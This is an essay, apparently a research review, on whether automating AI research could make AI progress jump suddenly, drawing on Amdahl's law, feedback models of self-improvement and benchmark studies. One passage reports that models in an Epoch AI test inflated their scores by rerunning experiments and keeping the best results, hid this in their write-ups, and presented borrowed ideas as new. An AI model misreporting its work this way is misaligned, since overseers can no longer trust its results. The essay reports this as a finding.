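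This example is now out of date. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude in November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It is still true that capable people can work on a valuable problem for generations without solving it. But a proof that long doesn't support the hope that hard problems have simple answers, although somebody may yet find a shorter one.

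Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to be little help with any serious intellectual work until shortly before it is superhuman. If he is right, its skill at AI research would jump along with its other skills, because they would all come from the same general ability. This would happen even if labs had already applied every existing method perfectly, so it would be a breakthrough rather than a catch-up jump.

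### Starting where language models stop

A new method might also arrive without causing much of a jump. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) is aimed at people who think that AI as capable as a human must be far off because it needs a new method. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which says that a situation will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. One simple version gives the chance of a new advance within the next $w$ years, when the last one came $t$ years ago:

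$$P = \frac{w}{t + w}$$

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so $t = 9$. That gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, there is a 50% chance within sixteen years and a 25% chance within a little over five. These estimates are very rough, and they depend on which advances count as equally important. But they show that even if a new method is needed, it may not take long to arrive.

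The essay then argues that the new method would probably take over where language models stop and improve at about the same rate. As long as language models keep getting better with scale, labs have little reason to risk anything else. If that ends, they will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and then progress will resume. Something like this seems to have happened in chipmaking, where the chip designer Jim Keller describes Moore's law, the long and regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as a series of separate techniques that each ran out and gave way to another.

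But the same premises could lead to a jump. If labs neglect a promising method for years because language models are still improving, they create the kind of delay that produces catch-up jumps. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that most of this time went into scaling up. Labs now have the computing power, so they could run a new method at full size almost at once. It might continue the old trend or leap well above it, depending on how good the method was.

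### Automating research of the current kind

Someone could agree with Byrnes that language models will never be generally intelligent and still expect them to automate AI research. People who hold this view point out that much of the work at the labs is trying small variations on known techniques, building practice tasks for models, and doing mathematics that isn't especially deep. Many of the results are easy to score, because researchers can check whether the new model makes fewer errors. Reinforcement learning and automated search already work on problems like this, so they might take over the research and make the remaining improvements very quickly. The result would be an extremely good language model that still couldn't do everything a person can.

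In this scenario, AI research could have a catch-up jump without any breakthrough, because the necessary methods already exist. But the labs' attention should also matter most here. They know about these methods and are trying hard to apply them, so the gains may well arrive gradually. A sudden jump would require the labs to have missed a good way of combining existing tools, much as Go programmers went years without using neural networks.

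An automated version of today's research might then discover the missing method. Byrnes doubts this and expects language models to remain research aids, comparable to a search engine or a programming library. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes that harder to believe, since searchengines had existed for decades without helping anyone prove it. But a proof is much easier to check than a new theory of learning, and finding such a theory may take research judgement that nobody knows how to train. If language models can find one anyway, the gradual automation of routine research could still end in a breakthrough.

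## The case that steady gains could become useful all at once

The labour speedup from AI, or the pace of progress, could jump without a new method or a sudden rise in skill. Models could get slightly better at AI research every month, as Christiano expects, while researchers see only a modest benefit for years and then a huge one within months. This wouldn't be a catch-up jump, because nobody would be applying a method that AI researchers had failed to use.

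The argument depends on research being a chain of tasks, each of which can start only when the previous one is finished. If AI makes one task very fast, the project still takes at least as long as the others combined.

### The slowest task sets the pace

Computer engineers call the relevant calculation Amdahl's law. Let $s$ be the share of the work that AI does, measured by how long that work used to take people, and let $k$ be how many times faster AI does it. A job that used to take one day now takes $1-s$ days of human work plus $s/k$ days of AI work, so

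$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

| Share of work automated | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

An AI that did half of a researcher's job instantly would only double the researcher's speed. Something like this may already be happening at Anthropic, where staff merge eight times as much code a day as before AI, but Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, infers only that the uplift to individual researchers is above two. (METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.)

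If AI does research tasks $k$ times faster than people, automating the last 1% of the work multiplies the overall speedup by $0.99 + 0.01k$. When AI is ten times faster, this last step adds only about 9%, and most of the benefit has arrived by the time AI does 90% of the work. The multiplier is about 2 when AI is 100 times faster and about 11 when it is 1,000 times faster. If AI is instant, the last 1% matters more than everything before it. A sharp final threshold therefore requires AI to be enormously faster than people at the tasks it has already taken over, and a lab can check that speed in advance.

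Suppose AI works 100 times faster than people and takes over another tenth of the work each year, starting from half. Although the automated share rises steadily, the speedup goes from 2.0 to 2.5, 3.3, 4.8, 9.2 and then 100 in the final year. By the calculation used for Go, that last step is a jump of roughly 50 years when the speedup is measured directly, or about five years on a logarithmic scale.

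This example probably exaggerates the final step, because it assumes that AI does the last tasks 100 times faster from the day it takes them over. Those tasks are likely to be the hardest for AI, and it might start out no faster at them than a person. In that case, the speedup would still be 50 when AI took over the last 1%. It would rise to 67 when AI did those tasks twice as fast as a person, and to 92 when it did them ten times as fast. The speedup would jump suddenly only if AI went quickly from being unable to do a task to doing it very fast.

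The formula also assumes people keep doing the same mix of work. If code takes almost no effort to write, researchers can write a lot more of it, perhaps to check ideas they once had to judge by instinct. Having more of one kind of work can then partly make up for a shortage of another.

The economists Jones and Tonetti think this kind of substitution is difficult in the economy as a whole. In their model, automation accelerates growth, but very slowly, because output depends on "weak links", tasks still done by human workers, who improve slowly. AI research may have fewer weak links than the wider economy because it happens almost entirely on computers, but it probably has at least one, research judgement. That weak link would keep the benefits of automation small until it was removed, and they could then arrive quickly.

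### Taking people out of the loop

One objection to a sudden jump is that going from AI doing 99.99% of the work to AI doing all of it seems unlikely to have a dramatic effect. The formula supports this, since even if AI is 1,000 times faster than people, automating the last 0.01% raises the overall speedup by only about 10%.

The usual reply is that the formula counts the time people spend working but leaves out the time spent waiting for them. For example, a project might have ten steps that each used to take a researcher a ten-hour day. AI now does each step in an hour, and a person spends five minutes approving the result before the next step can start. By the formula, AI does over 99% of the work and the project should go about nine times faster. But if the person checks results only once a day, the project still takes ten days, whereas it would take ten hours without the approvals.

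This effect is large for a single project but smaller for a lab. Agents can work on other projects while one waits for approval, so the lab may get just as much done. Waiting slows the lab mainly when later work depends on earlier results, as when each new model builds on the last.

People might also stop checking every result in a whole class of work at once. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake 36% of the time, so someone has to check everything. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time, and a lab may decide that checking a sample is enough. That decision would remove most of the wait for human checks, even though the model had improved only slightly.

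In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to imagine a lab with fewer researchers and much less time than today's labs, but the same total computing power. Anyone who expects this lab to make far less progress should also expect a lab with a huge staff of fast automated researchers to make far more. The comparison is useful because it separates time and labour from computing power, and because people have better intuitions about slow companies than about superhuman ones. But it doesn't establish how large the gain would be, since halving a lab's researchers could slow progress much more than doubling them would speed it up.

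A commenter on *Slow corporations* made a similar point about parallel work. A thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times, and somebody would have to manage the groups and combine their results. The commenter broadly accepted the argument, but thought progress was more likely to become 10 times faster than 20 times faster.

### How long the handover might take

Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) distinguishes how sudden a change is from how big it is. Suddenness is how long it takes to go from progress driven by people to progress driven by AI, and the initial speed-up is how much faster progress is at the end of that period than at the start. If progress became ten times faster over ten years, the pace would rise by about 26% a year, which is a large change but not a sudden one. A doubling of the pace within three months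 would be much smaller but much more sudden.

To measure how sudden the handover would be, Forethought compares how much progress would speed up with 1% more AI workers and with 1% more human ones. The handover starts when the extra AI workers would add more than a tenth as much speed as the extra humans, and ends when they would add more than nine tenths as much. Forethought admits that these limits are arbitrary, and thinks the handover could take anywhere from months to decades.

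It gives two reasons why the handover won't be instant. First, improvements take time to have an effect. Training a new state-of-the-art model takes about three months, getting a new chip design into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. Second, people automate tasks one at a time, and more slowly when the tasks are varied, take a long time, or produce little data.

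The three-month lag limits how often a lab can replace its best model, but not how much better the new one is. A lab could train for three months and end up with a model that does twice as much useful research as the last. Some improvements can also arrive much sooner, such as those from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that better algorithms could also shorten the main training runs, since the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every six months. But if labs use those savings to train a more capable model instead, the run takes as long as before.

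Forethought expects AI to take over the development of AI software more suddenly than chip design or chip production. Software tasks are less varied and entirely virtual, there is a lot of data about them online, and the experts already work at the companies doing the automating. Paleka expects AI research to advance more smoothly than other intellectual work, but the two views are compatible because Forethought is comparing software with hardware. Both think that once AI has sped up software research, automation elsewhere could be very sudden.

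The speed-up could be large because a few hundred people do the software research at a leading lab now, and AI could replace them with the equivalent of millions. Forethought estimates an initial speed-up of 2 to 20 times, but calls this very speculative. Its *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports the same range from interviews with AI researchers. The researchers thought that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck, but that AI could get a lot more out of each experiment by designing it better, running it at a smaller scale, or choosing projects more carefully.

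### Many tasks, many curves

The handover may also be a series of overlapping S-curves rather than a single transition, with one curve for each kind of work that goes into building a model, such as finding bugs in training code, cleaning data, running small experiments and coming up with ideas. Each curve shows how much better the next model becomes as the AI doing that work gets more capable. The curve is flat at first because the AI is too weak to help, then rises steeply, and flattens again when the easy improvements run out.

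Whether progress jumps depends on how many kinds of research work models master at around the same time. Suppose there are five kinds of work, and each adds 20 points to the yearly rate of progress once models are good enough at it. The rate rises by 20 points a year if models master one kind each year, but by 100 points in a single year if they master all five in that year.

The second case is possible if the five kinds of work depend on a shared ability, such as working for many hours without losing track of the goal. It seems less likely if the kinds of work differ a lot in difficulty. Fairly weak models can help clean data, but coming up with original ideas that are expensive to test is probably one of the last things AI will do well.

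Weaker models helped to build today's best model, so when a new model becomes useful for some kind of work, the main benefit also comes one generation later, in its successor. A burst of new abilities this year could lead to a burst of progress next year.

In this account, the gains add up. A model that fixes bugs in training code makes training cheaper even if it never produces a useful research idea. Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, one slow task limits how much the whole process can speed up. AI research probably combines the two, so progress is less likely to depend on automating one final task. The S-curves have no units, and people can only guess where to place them, so the S-curve account explains how a jump might happen but gives little reason to expect one.

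### From labour to progress

Even a sudden increase in research labour has to pass through experiment compute before it affects the pace of progress. If $L$ is how many times more labour a lab has than before, and $E$ how many times more experiment compute, the simplest model is

$$\text{pace} = L^{a} \times E^{1-a}$$

where $a$ is the weight of labour. If labour and compute matter equally, $a$ is one half. Nine times the labour with the same compute then gives three times the pace.

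Labour may matter less than that. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, estimated the weights from spending. If a lab spends its money well, an extra dollar should be equally useful on people or on chips, and in this model each input's weight then equals its share of spending. They put compute's weight at about two thirds, which leaves a third for labour. Nine times the labour would then give 2.1 times the pace, and tripling the pace would take 27 times the labour.

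This makes the jump in Amdahl's law much smaller. For an AI ten times faster than people, automating 50%, 90%, 99% and 100% of the work would raise the pace to 1.2, 1.7, 2.1 and 2.2 times what it was. If AI were instant and did 99% of the work, the speedup of 100 would raise the pace to 4.6 times what it was. The pace could still rise abruptly at the end, but only if labour increased by a huge factor.

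In Forethought's scenario, millions of AI workers would replace hundreds of people, multiplying the workforce by roughly 10,000. Research would then go 100 times faster with equal weights, or 22 times faster with a weight of one third on labor, which is close to the top of the range from 2 to 20. But the formula becomes unreliable for such large numbers. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

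A stricter model would assume that more labour is useless without more compute, and vice versa. Nine times the labour would then give no extra progress once the chips were fully used. Research that Ho and Whitfill discuss found that labour can replace compute fairly easily if small experiments are enough, but hardly at all if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. How easily labour can replace compute may be the most important uncertainty in the calculation. It depends on how many useful ideas a lab can test with small experiments. Ho and Whitfill think the best way to find out is to randomly assign teams different compute budgets and compare what they achieve.

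### When better AI speeds up the next AI

So far, AI has made research faster without that research making AI better at research. Adding this feedback gives smooth gains another way to have a sudden effect. Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, works out how much faster progress would be after full automation if the feedback were too weak to make progress keep accelerating. If each improvement leads to a further improvement $r$ times as large, the total is

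$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

When $r$ is 0.5, feedback doubles the original gain. At 0.8 it multiplies the gain by 5, at 0.9 by 10, and at 0.95 by 20, so equal increases in feedback strength have larger and larger effects. Under Davidson's best guesses for the inputs, software progress becomes 3.3 times faster. If software accounts for half of AI progress and growing compute for the rest, overall AI progress becomes about 2.1 times faster.

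At $r = 1$ the sum no longer has a limit, and Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor applies. In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much it matters that mediocre self-improvement comes before great self-improvement. Yudkowsky pointed out that "before" could mean five days as easily as five years.

The reactor is a poor guide to the timing, though. Its output changes abruptly at the threshold because thousands of generations of neutrons pass almost at once. If a generation of AI takes three months to train, ten years contain only 40 generations. A factor of 1.001 per generation would then produce 4% growth over the decade, and a factor of 0.999 a 4% decline, so nobody would notice AI crossing the threshold. A sudden change would require the feedback to go well past the threshold, or each generation to become much shorter.

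In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They describe a feedback loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models do more research, and more research produces better algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating only if the strengths of these links, multiplied together, come to more than 1.

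They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their estimate works roughly like this:

1. Algorithmic efficiency means how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given capability. Doubling it raises ECI by about 4.5 points, if it has the same effect as doubling the computing power.
2. Algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both been tripling every year or so. This suggests that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency.
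3. To keep the loop going, the extra 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which works out at roughly 15% for each point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure has been about 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Over about the same period, the company's engineers' estimates of their own uplift from AI rose to four times, from what may have been almost no benefit. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. A rate of 15% a point would have required a rise of around tenfold.

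An average can hide a recent change. If the whole rise had come in the last eight points, each would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. But engineers may overestimate their own uplift, and labour is only part of research effort. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of one third for labour, quadrupling labour multiplies research effort by only 1.6. That is about 3% a point, or 6% if the whole rise came in the last eight points. Cunningham and colleagues say the figure has probably been rising and could pass the threshold in the near future.

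A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing the computing power that process needs by a factor of ten reduces the total by a factor of about 1.8, and eliminating it entirely would only halve the total. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to computing power instead of working time. There may also be a ceiling. If a program already uses its chips at 50% of their capacity, research can at most double that. The result would be a "growth spurt", a period of fast progress that slows down when AI can't help with the remaining improvements. The expected boosts are larger for work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster, than for new network designs.

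From outside, the start of a growth spurt could look just like the start of a lasting acceleration. In the short note *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (not the longer work of the same title), Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) list shortages of data, training compute and experiments among the things that could end a spurt. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They think the most uncertain link in the loop is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

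Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides a similar loop into three stages and describes how new evidence from METR changed his view of each:

- **From capability to labour.** A moderate rise in ECI had recently produced a large rise in the research labour that AI supplies, so Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to.
- **From labour to total research effort.** Extra labour had already made research about twice as fast, with no matching acceleration in compute. He thinks this rules out the strictest bottleneck models, but compute could still become a bottleneck later.
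- **From research effort to capability.** Some recent progress, such as the gains from reinforcement learning, came because improvements were easier to find than expected. He thinks this stage is slightly stronger than he had believed.

A further complication in the second stage is that some algorithms are useful only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which the computing power used to train a model limits how much it can gain from better algorithms. If AI researchers made a sudden leap in algorithms, models would improve only up to that limit until the lab had more chips, so the leap would reach users gradually, at the speed of chip production.

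Davidson concludes that an acceleration has become more likely, though the evidence is still inconclusive. He changed his timelines much more, and now expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner than before. Even if the feedback never becomes strong enough to keep accelerating progress, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

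## Which parts of AI research models still do badly

Full automation would require models to be good at every part of AI research, but their skill currently varies a lot from one part to another. They may be worse at some parts than existing methods allow, even if they aren't at others.

### Sixty tasks

Economists who study automation often start from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks in each. It is too coarse for AI research. The closest job has 15 tasks, and the first is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost any computing work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. One category covers watching training runs for faults, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service that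 customers use stable.

Epoch AI also rated how far current models automate each task:

| Rating | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| 0 | People do all of it, and AI adds nothing |
| 1 | People do it, and AI is occasionally handy for looking things up or polishing text |
| 2 | People do most of it and review everything, but AI speeds up some parts |
| 3 | AI does large chunks under close direction, and people make the decisions |
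| 4 | AI does most of it from a general request, and people supervise and approve |
| 5 | AI does all of it with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, and that a list based on how people work could miss ways of doing research that only AI would use. But repeating the ratings every few months could reveal a jump that a single benchmark would not show. For example, if twenty tasks moved from 2 to 4 in the same quarter, that would be hard to explain as steady progress.

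The list splits work that involves judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training recipe, into especially small parts because people disagree about how well AI does it. Researchers therefore need judgement at many points in a project, not just in one task at the end.

### Work with quick answers

Models do best at checkable tasks, whose success a computer can test quickly. METR tests models on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also attempted. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports the latest time horizons, which reached up to 27 hours for public models by November 2026 on new, harder checkable tasks. On coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

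The time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. A model four years ahead of this trend, roughly as AlphaGo was in Go, would have a time horizon of about 270,000 hours, or 135 years of full-time work, instead of 27 hours. A much smaller jump would still matter, but performance on checkable tasks is already rising so fast that this part of AI research hardly seems neglected.

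A time horizon can also appear to jump when the model has improved only slightly. The usual calculation assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so a small improvement could raise a model's time horizon fifteenfold, from two minutes to half an hour. Going from 30 minutes to five hours takes much more improvement than going from three minutes to 30. Today's best models are well past this range, although there may be a similar one among tasks that take people weeks.

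Models have so far succeeded in checkable research mostly through good execution. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* counts four recent improvements made with help from AI systems in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. It also describes an AI system that wrote a GPU program for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, that was over 15% better than the best human version. The engineers who set that task thought the system's strategy was similar to that of the best people, "but executed better".

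People made the deeper contributions to the speedrun, such as Muon, a new way of adjusting a network during training that cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. The speedrun has a clear score, so a lack of feedback can't explain why AI contributed less. But Muon dates from October 2024, when models could do very little research and people faced little competition from them for the easiest discoveries.

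### Requests from real researchers

Models do worse on the work that researchers actually give them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs finished models.

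The inference figure doesn't fit well with the idea that models have mastered engineering and lack only judgement. Inference code is fairly easy to check, since people can measure whether it runs correctly and how fast. Models may struggle here because a change has to work inside a very large program that many other people are also changing, while benchmark tasks are usually more self-contained.

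Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons measured on benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks that models can complete in real work. Naam uses an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%, and compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with benchmark-based estimates for the same models. The benchmark estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam puts the real horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

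An 80% standard is harsh when tasks are messy. Some of the requests may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% were, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The gap looks smaller at METR's 50% standard. If agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon is probably around two or three hours, compared with 27 hours on METR's new tasks. That is still about a tenfold difference, although the two figures may come from different models.

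The newest public models still have this problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Inventing a training method

Everyday requests mostly ask for help with somebody else's idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test of whether models can make a discovery from start to finish. Epoch AI chose a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper. Each had to invent a technique that beat the same strong baseline, with 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. The natural measure of success is how much of SDPO's gain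 they achieved:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{\text{model's method} - \text{baseline}}{\text{SDPO} - \text{baseline}}$$

Sol's method achieved 35% on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The share fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared methods after similar amounts of training time and left out gains that broke the spirit of the task. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. In a longer report with the same title, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's share at 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement because it is so close to zero.

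Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will be about 1.5 points above its average. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also presented borrowed ideas as new. A person would have to check all of this before using the results, which would use up some of the time the models saved.

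Newer models did better, but they already had the answer. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it didn't disclose. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but stopped after several disappointing experiments. In a separate trial, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the original paper. None of these attempts matched the paper's result, so as well as lacking ideas, the models have trouble making a good idea work when the first few experiments go badly.

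This task had a numerical score, like the nanoGPT speedrun. The main difference is that the models needed a training run to get each score, and could do only a limited number of runs. The amount of feedback models can get may therefore matter as much as whether they get any. The 15% result is also less bad than it seems, because SDPO is a publishable method, and many capable human researchers with the same budget would fail to find one. Epoch AI has also compared models with only one paper so far.

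### Questions without a score

For many research questions, nobody knows in advance what a good answer would look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) worked with the researchers behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. These researchers wrote down their main questions without hinting at promising approaches. One question was about the personas language models can take on and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has received data unlike what it was built for.

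For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time to do the research and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the papers as they would for the conference.

The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

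But the original authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial data sets and abandoned them after weak negative results. The agent working on tables tried six signals that might reveal unfamiliar data. When none worked, it took this as evidence that a model's internal workings held no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that "a huge leap". The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

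The agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human authors later found. It objected that six failed signals didn't prove there was nothing to find. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never rethought the study.

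When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared, so a quirk of one model or program is less likely to have caused them. But two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers may have been biased, since they knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Bias is a less likely explanation for conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments, or for papers that ran over the conference's page limit.

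Results on METR's open-ended tasks are slightly more hopeful. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But it also quotes METR as saying that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

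The accounts leave very different impressions, but they are compatible if the bar is lower than what METR would need to use a design. METR describes real improvement within a year, which is easy to miss if you count only useful designs. If the improvement continues, that count could stay at zero for a while and then rise quickly, even though the designs improved steadily.

### Why research judgement is hard to train

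Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts, and scores for research judgement are few, late and costly.

Suppose a typical research project succeeds 10% of the time, and a better way of choosing experiments would raise that to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, a lab would need to run about 3,800 projects with each method. Running that many short coding exercises could take an afternoon. Running that many projects like those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues would cost up to $23 million for model use alone, and would take almost a week even if they all ran at once.

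A large lab could afford that, so cost isn't a complete barrier. Training also adjusts many habits at once, so the lab wouldn't have to pay the full cost for each one. But a project involves hundreds of decisions, and a single grade at the end is a poor guide to which of them were good. A project can succeed by luck despite bad choices, or fail because a well-chosen idea turned out to be wrong.

Money can't remove some of the delays. A lab can confirm some improvements only by training a full-sized model, which it can do only a few times a year, however many small projects it runs in parallel.

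AI reviewers might let labs train research judgement faster. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models are better at judging research than at producing it. If so, a lab could train a model on thousands of projects, using the AI reviewers' verdicts as scores instead of waiting for human experts. This is perhaps the most plausible route to a catch-up jump in research judgement, because the labs already have both reinforcement learning and AI reviewers.

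It isn't clear that the AI reviewers are good enough. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Another AI reviewer in the same study recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. Models also did worse than people on a METR task that involved scoring philosophical arguments. A model trained to satisfy an unreliable reviewer might learn to write convincing papers instead of doing good research. In Epoch AI's test, Sol and Fable 5 inflated their scores even though the measure was a plain number.

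A lab could also ask models to predict the results of experiments that its staff have already run. Scoring would be easy because the lab would know the answers. But its records contain only experiments that somebody thought worth running, and predicting a result is a different skill from noticing that everyone is asking the wrong question.

### Would the gap close suddenly?

If labs try reinforcement learning on whole research projects despite these problems, as Paleka expects, they will probably start with very small models and one-hour projects, then move to longer projects as the results improve. How suddenly research judgement improves would depend on how well lessons from short projects carry over to long ones. If learning to choose good one-hour experiments also makes a model good at planning three-month projects, a lab could do most of the training on short, cheap projects and get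 a large improvement all at once. Otherwise, it would have to pay for longer and longer projects, and progress would be gradual.

Some evidence suggests that gains from training don't automatically carry over to other kinds of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where labs can score answers automatically. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. This may be because labs hadn't focused their recent reinforcement learning on that setup, but Epoch AI had too little earlier data to be sure. Even where progress sped up, Epoch AI describes an acceleration, which is less abrupt than a sudden jump.

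Many AI researchers also expect a gradual path. The researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and they have been right so far. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them described models progressing from coding assistants to more autonomous systems that could eventually make scientific discoveries.

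One researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues in an interview that a model that was really good at coding would be "almost already very good at ML R&D". The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied are evidence against this, since they did all the coding and still produced poor research. The interviews are also weak evidence of how suddenly the automation of AI research will advance. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and Field and colleagues recruited some of them because they had written about AI that improves itself. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading labs, who may know more about unreleased models but also have more reason to believe in them.

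Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. In an earlier essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology), Kapoor and Narayanan argued that progress on checkable tasks could make AI systems much more efficient but wouldn't by itself produce explosive progress, though they didn't claim this was settled. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of the work at leading labs depends on open-ended research. If most of that work consists of improving results on measures the labs already have, the models' weak judgement will hold the labs back less.

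A growing gap between models' engineering skill and their judgement doesn't make a sudden change less likely, because the more their engineering skill exceeds their judgement, the more they would gain from better judgement. But a large gap isn't evidence that anyone knows how to close it.

In some ways, AI research does look like a field where models are lagging but could catch up. A program can check whether an agent kept to a page limit, spent enough of its budget or gave up on a plan too early, so labs could train models to avoid these mistakes with existing methods. Better agent software might prevent some of them without any training. Fixing several of these mistakes at once could make agents noticeably more useful within one generation of models.

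Models are still bad at judging which questions matter and when the evidence is good enough. Reinforcement learning on whole projects might teach this, but nobody has yet shown that it does. The labs already know about that idea, so a jump in this part of AI research would most likely come from a new way of training judgement, or from the discovery that AI reviewers are already reliable enough to train on.

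## Whether AI's contribution inside the labs has already jumped

A model with poor research judgement can still speed up researchers who have good judgement. Labs have used AI to write code for several years, so a jump in its contribution might already show in how much their researchers get done or how fast their models improve. Both are hard to measure. An early attempt studied individual programmers, and the result surprised them.

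### One developer at a time

In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on a randomly chosen subset of their tasks. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, so the labour speedup for this kind of work was below 1.

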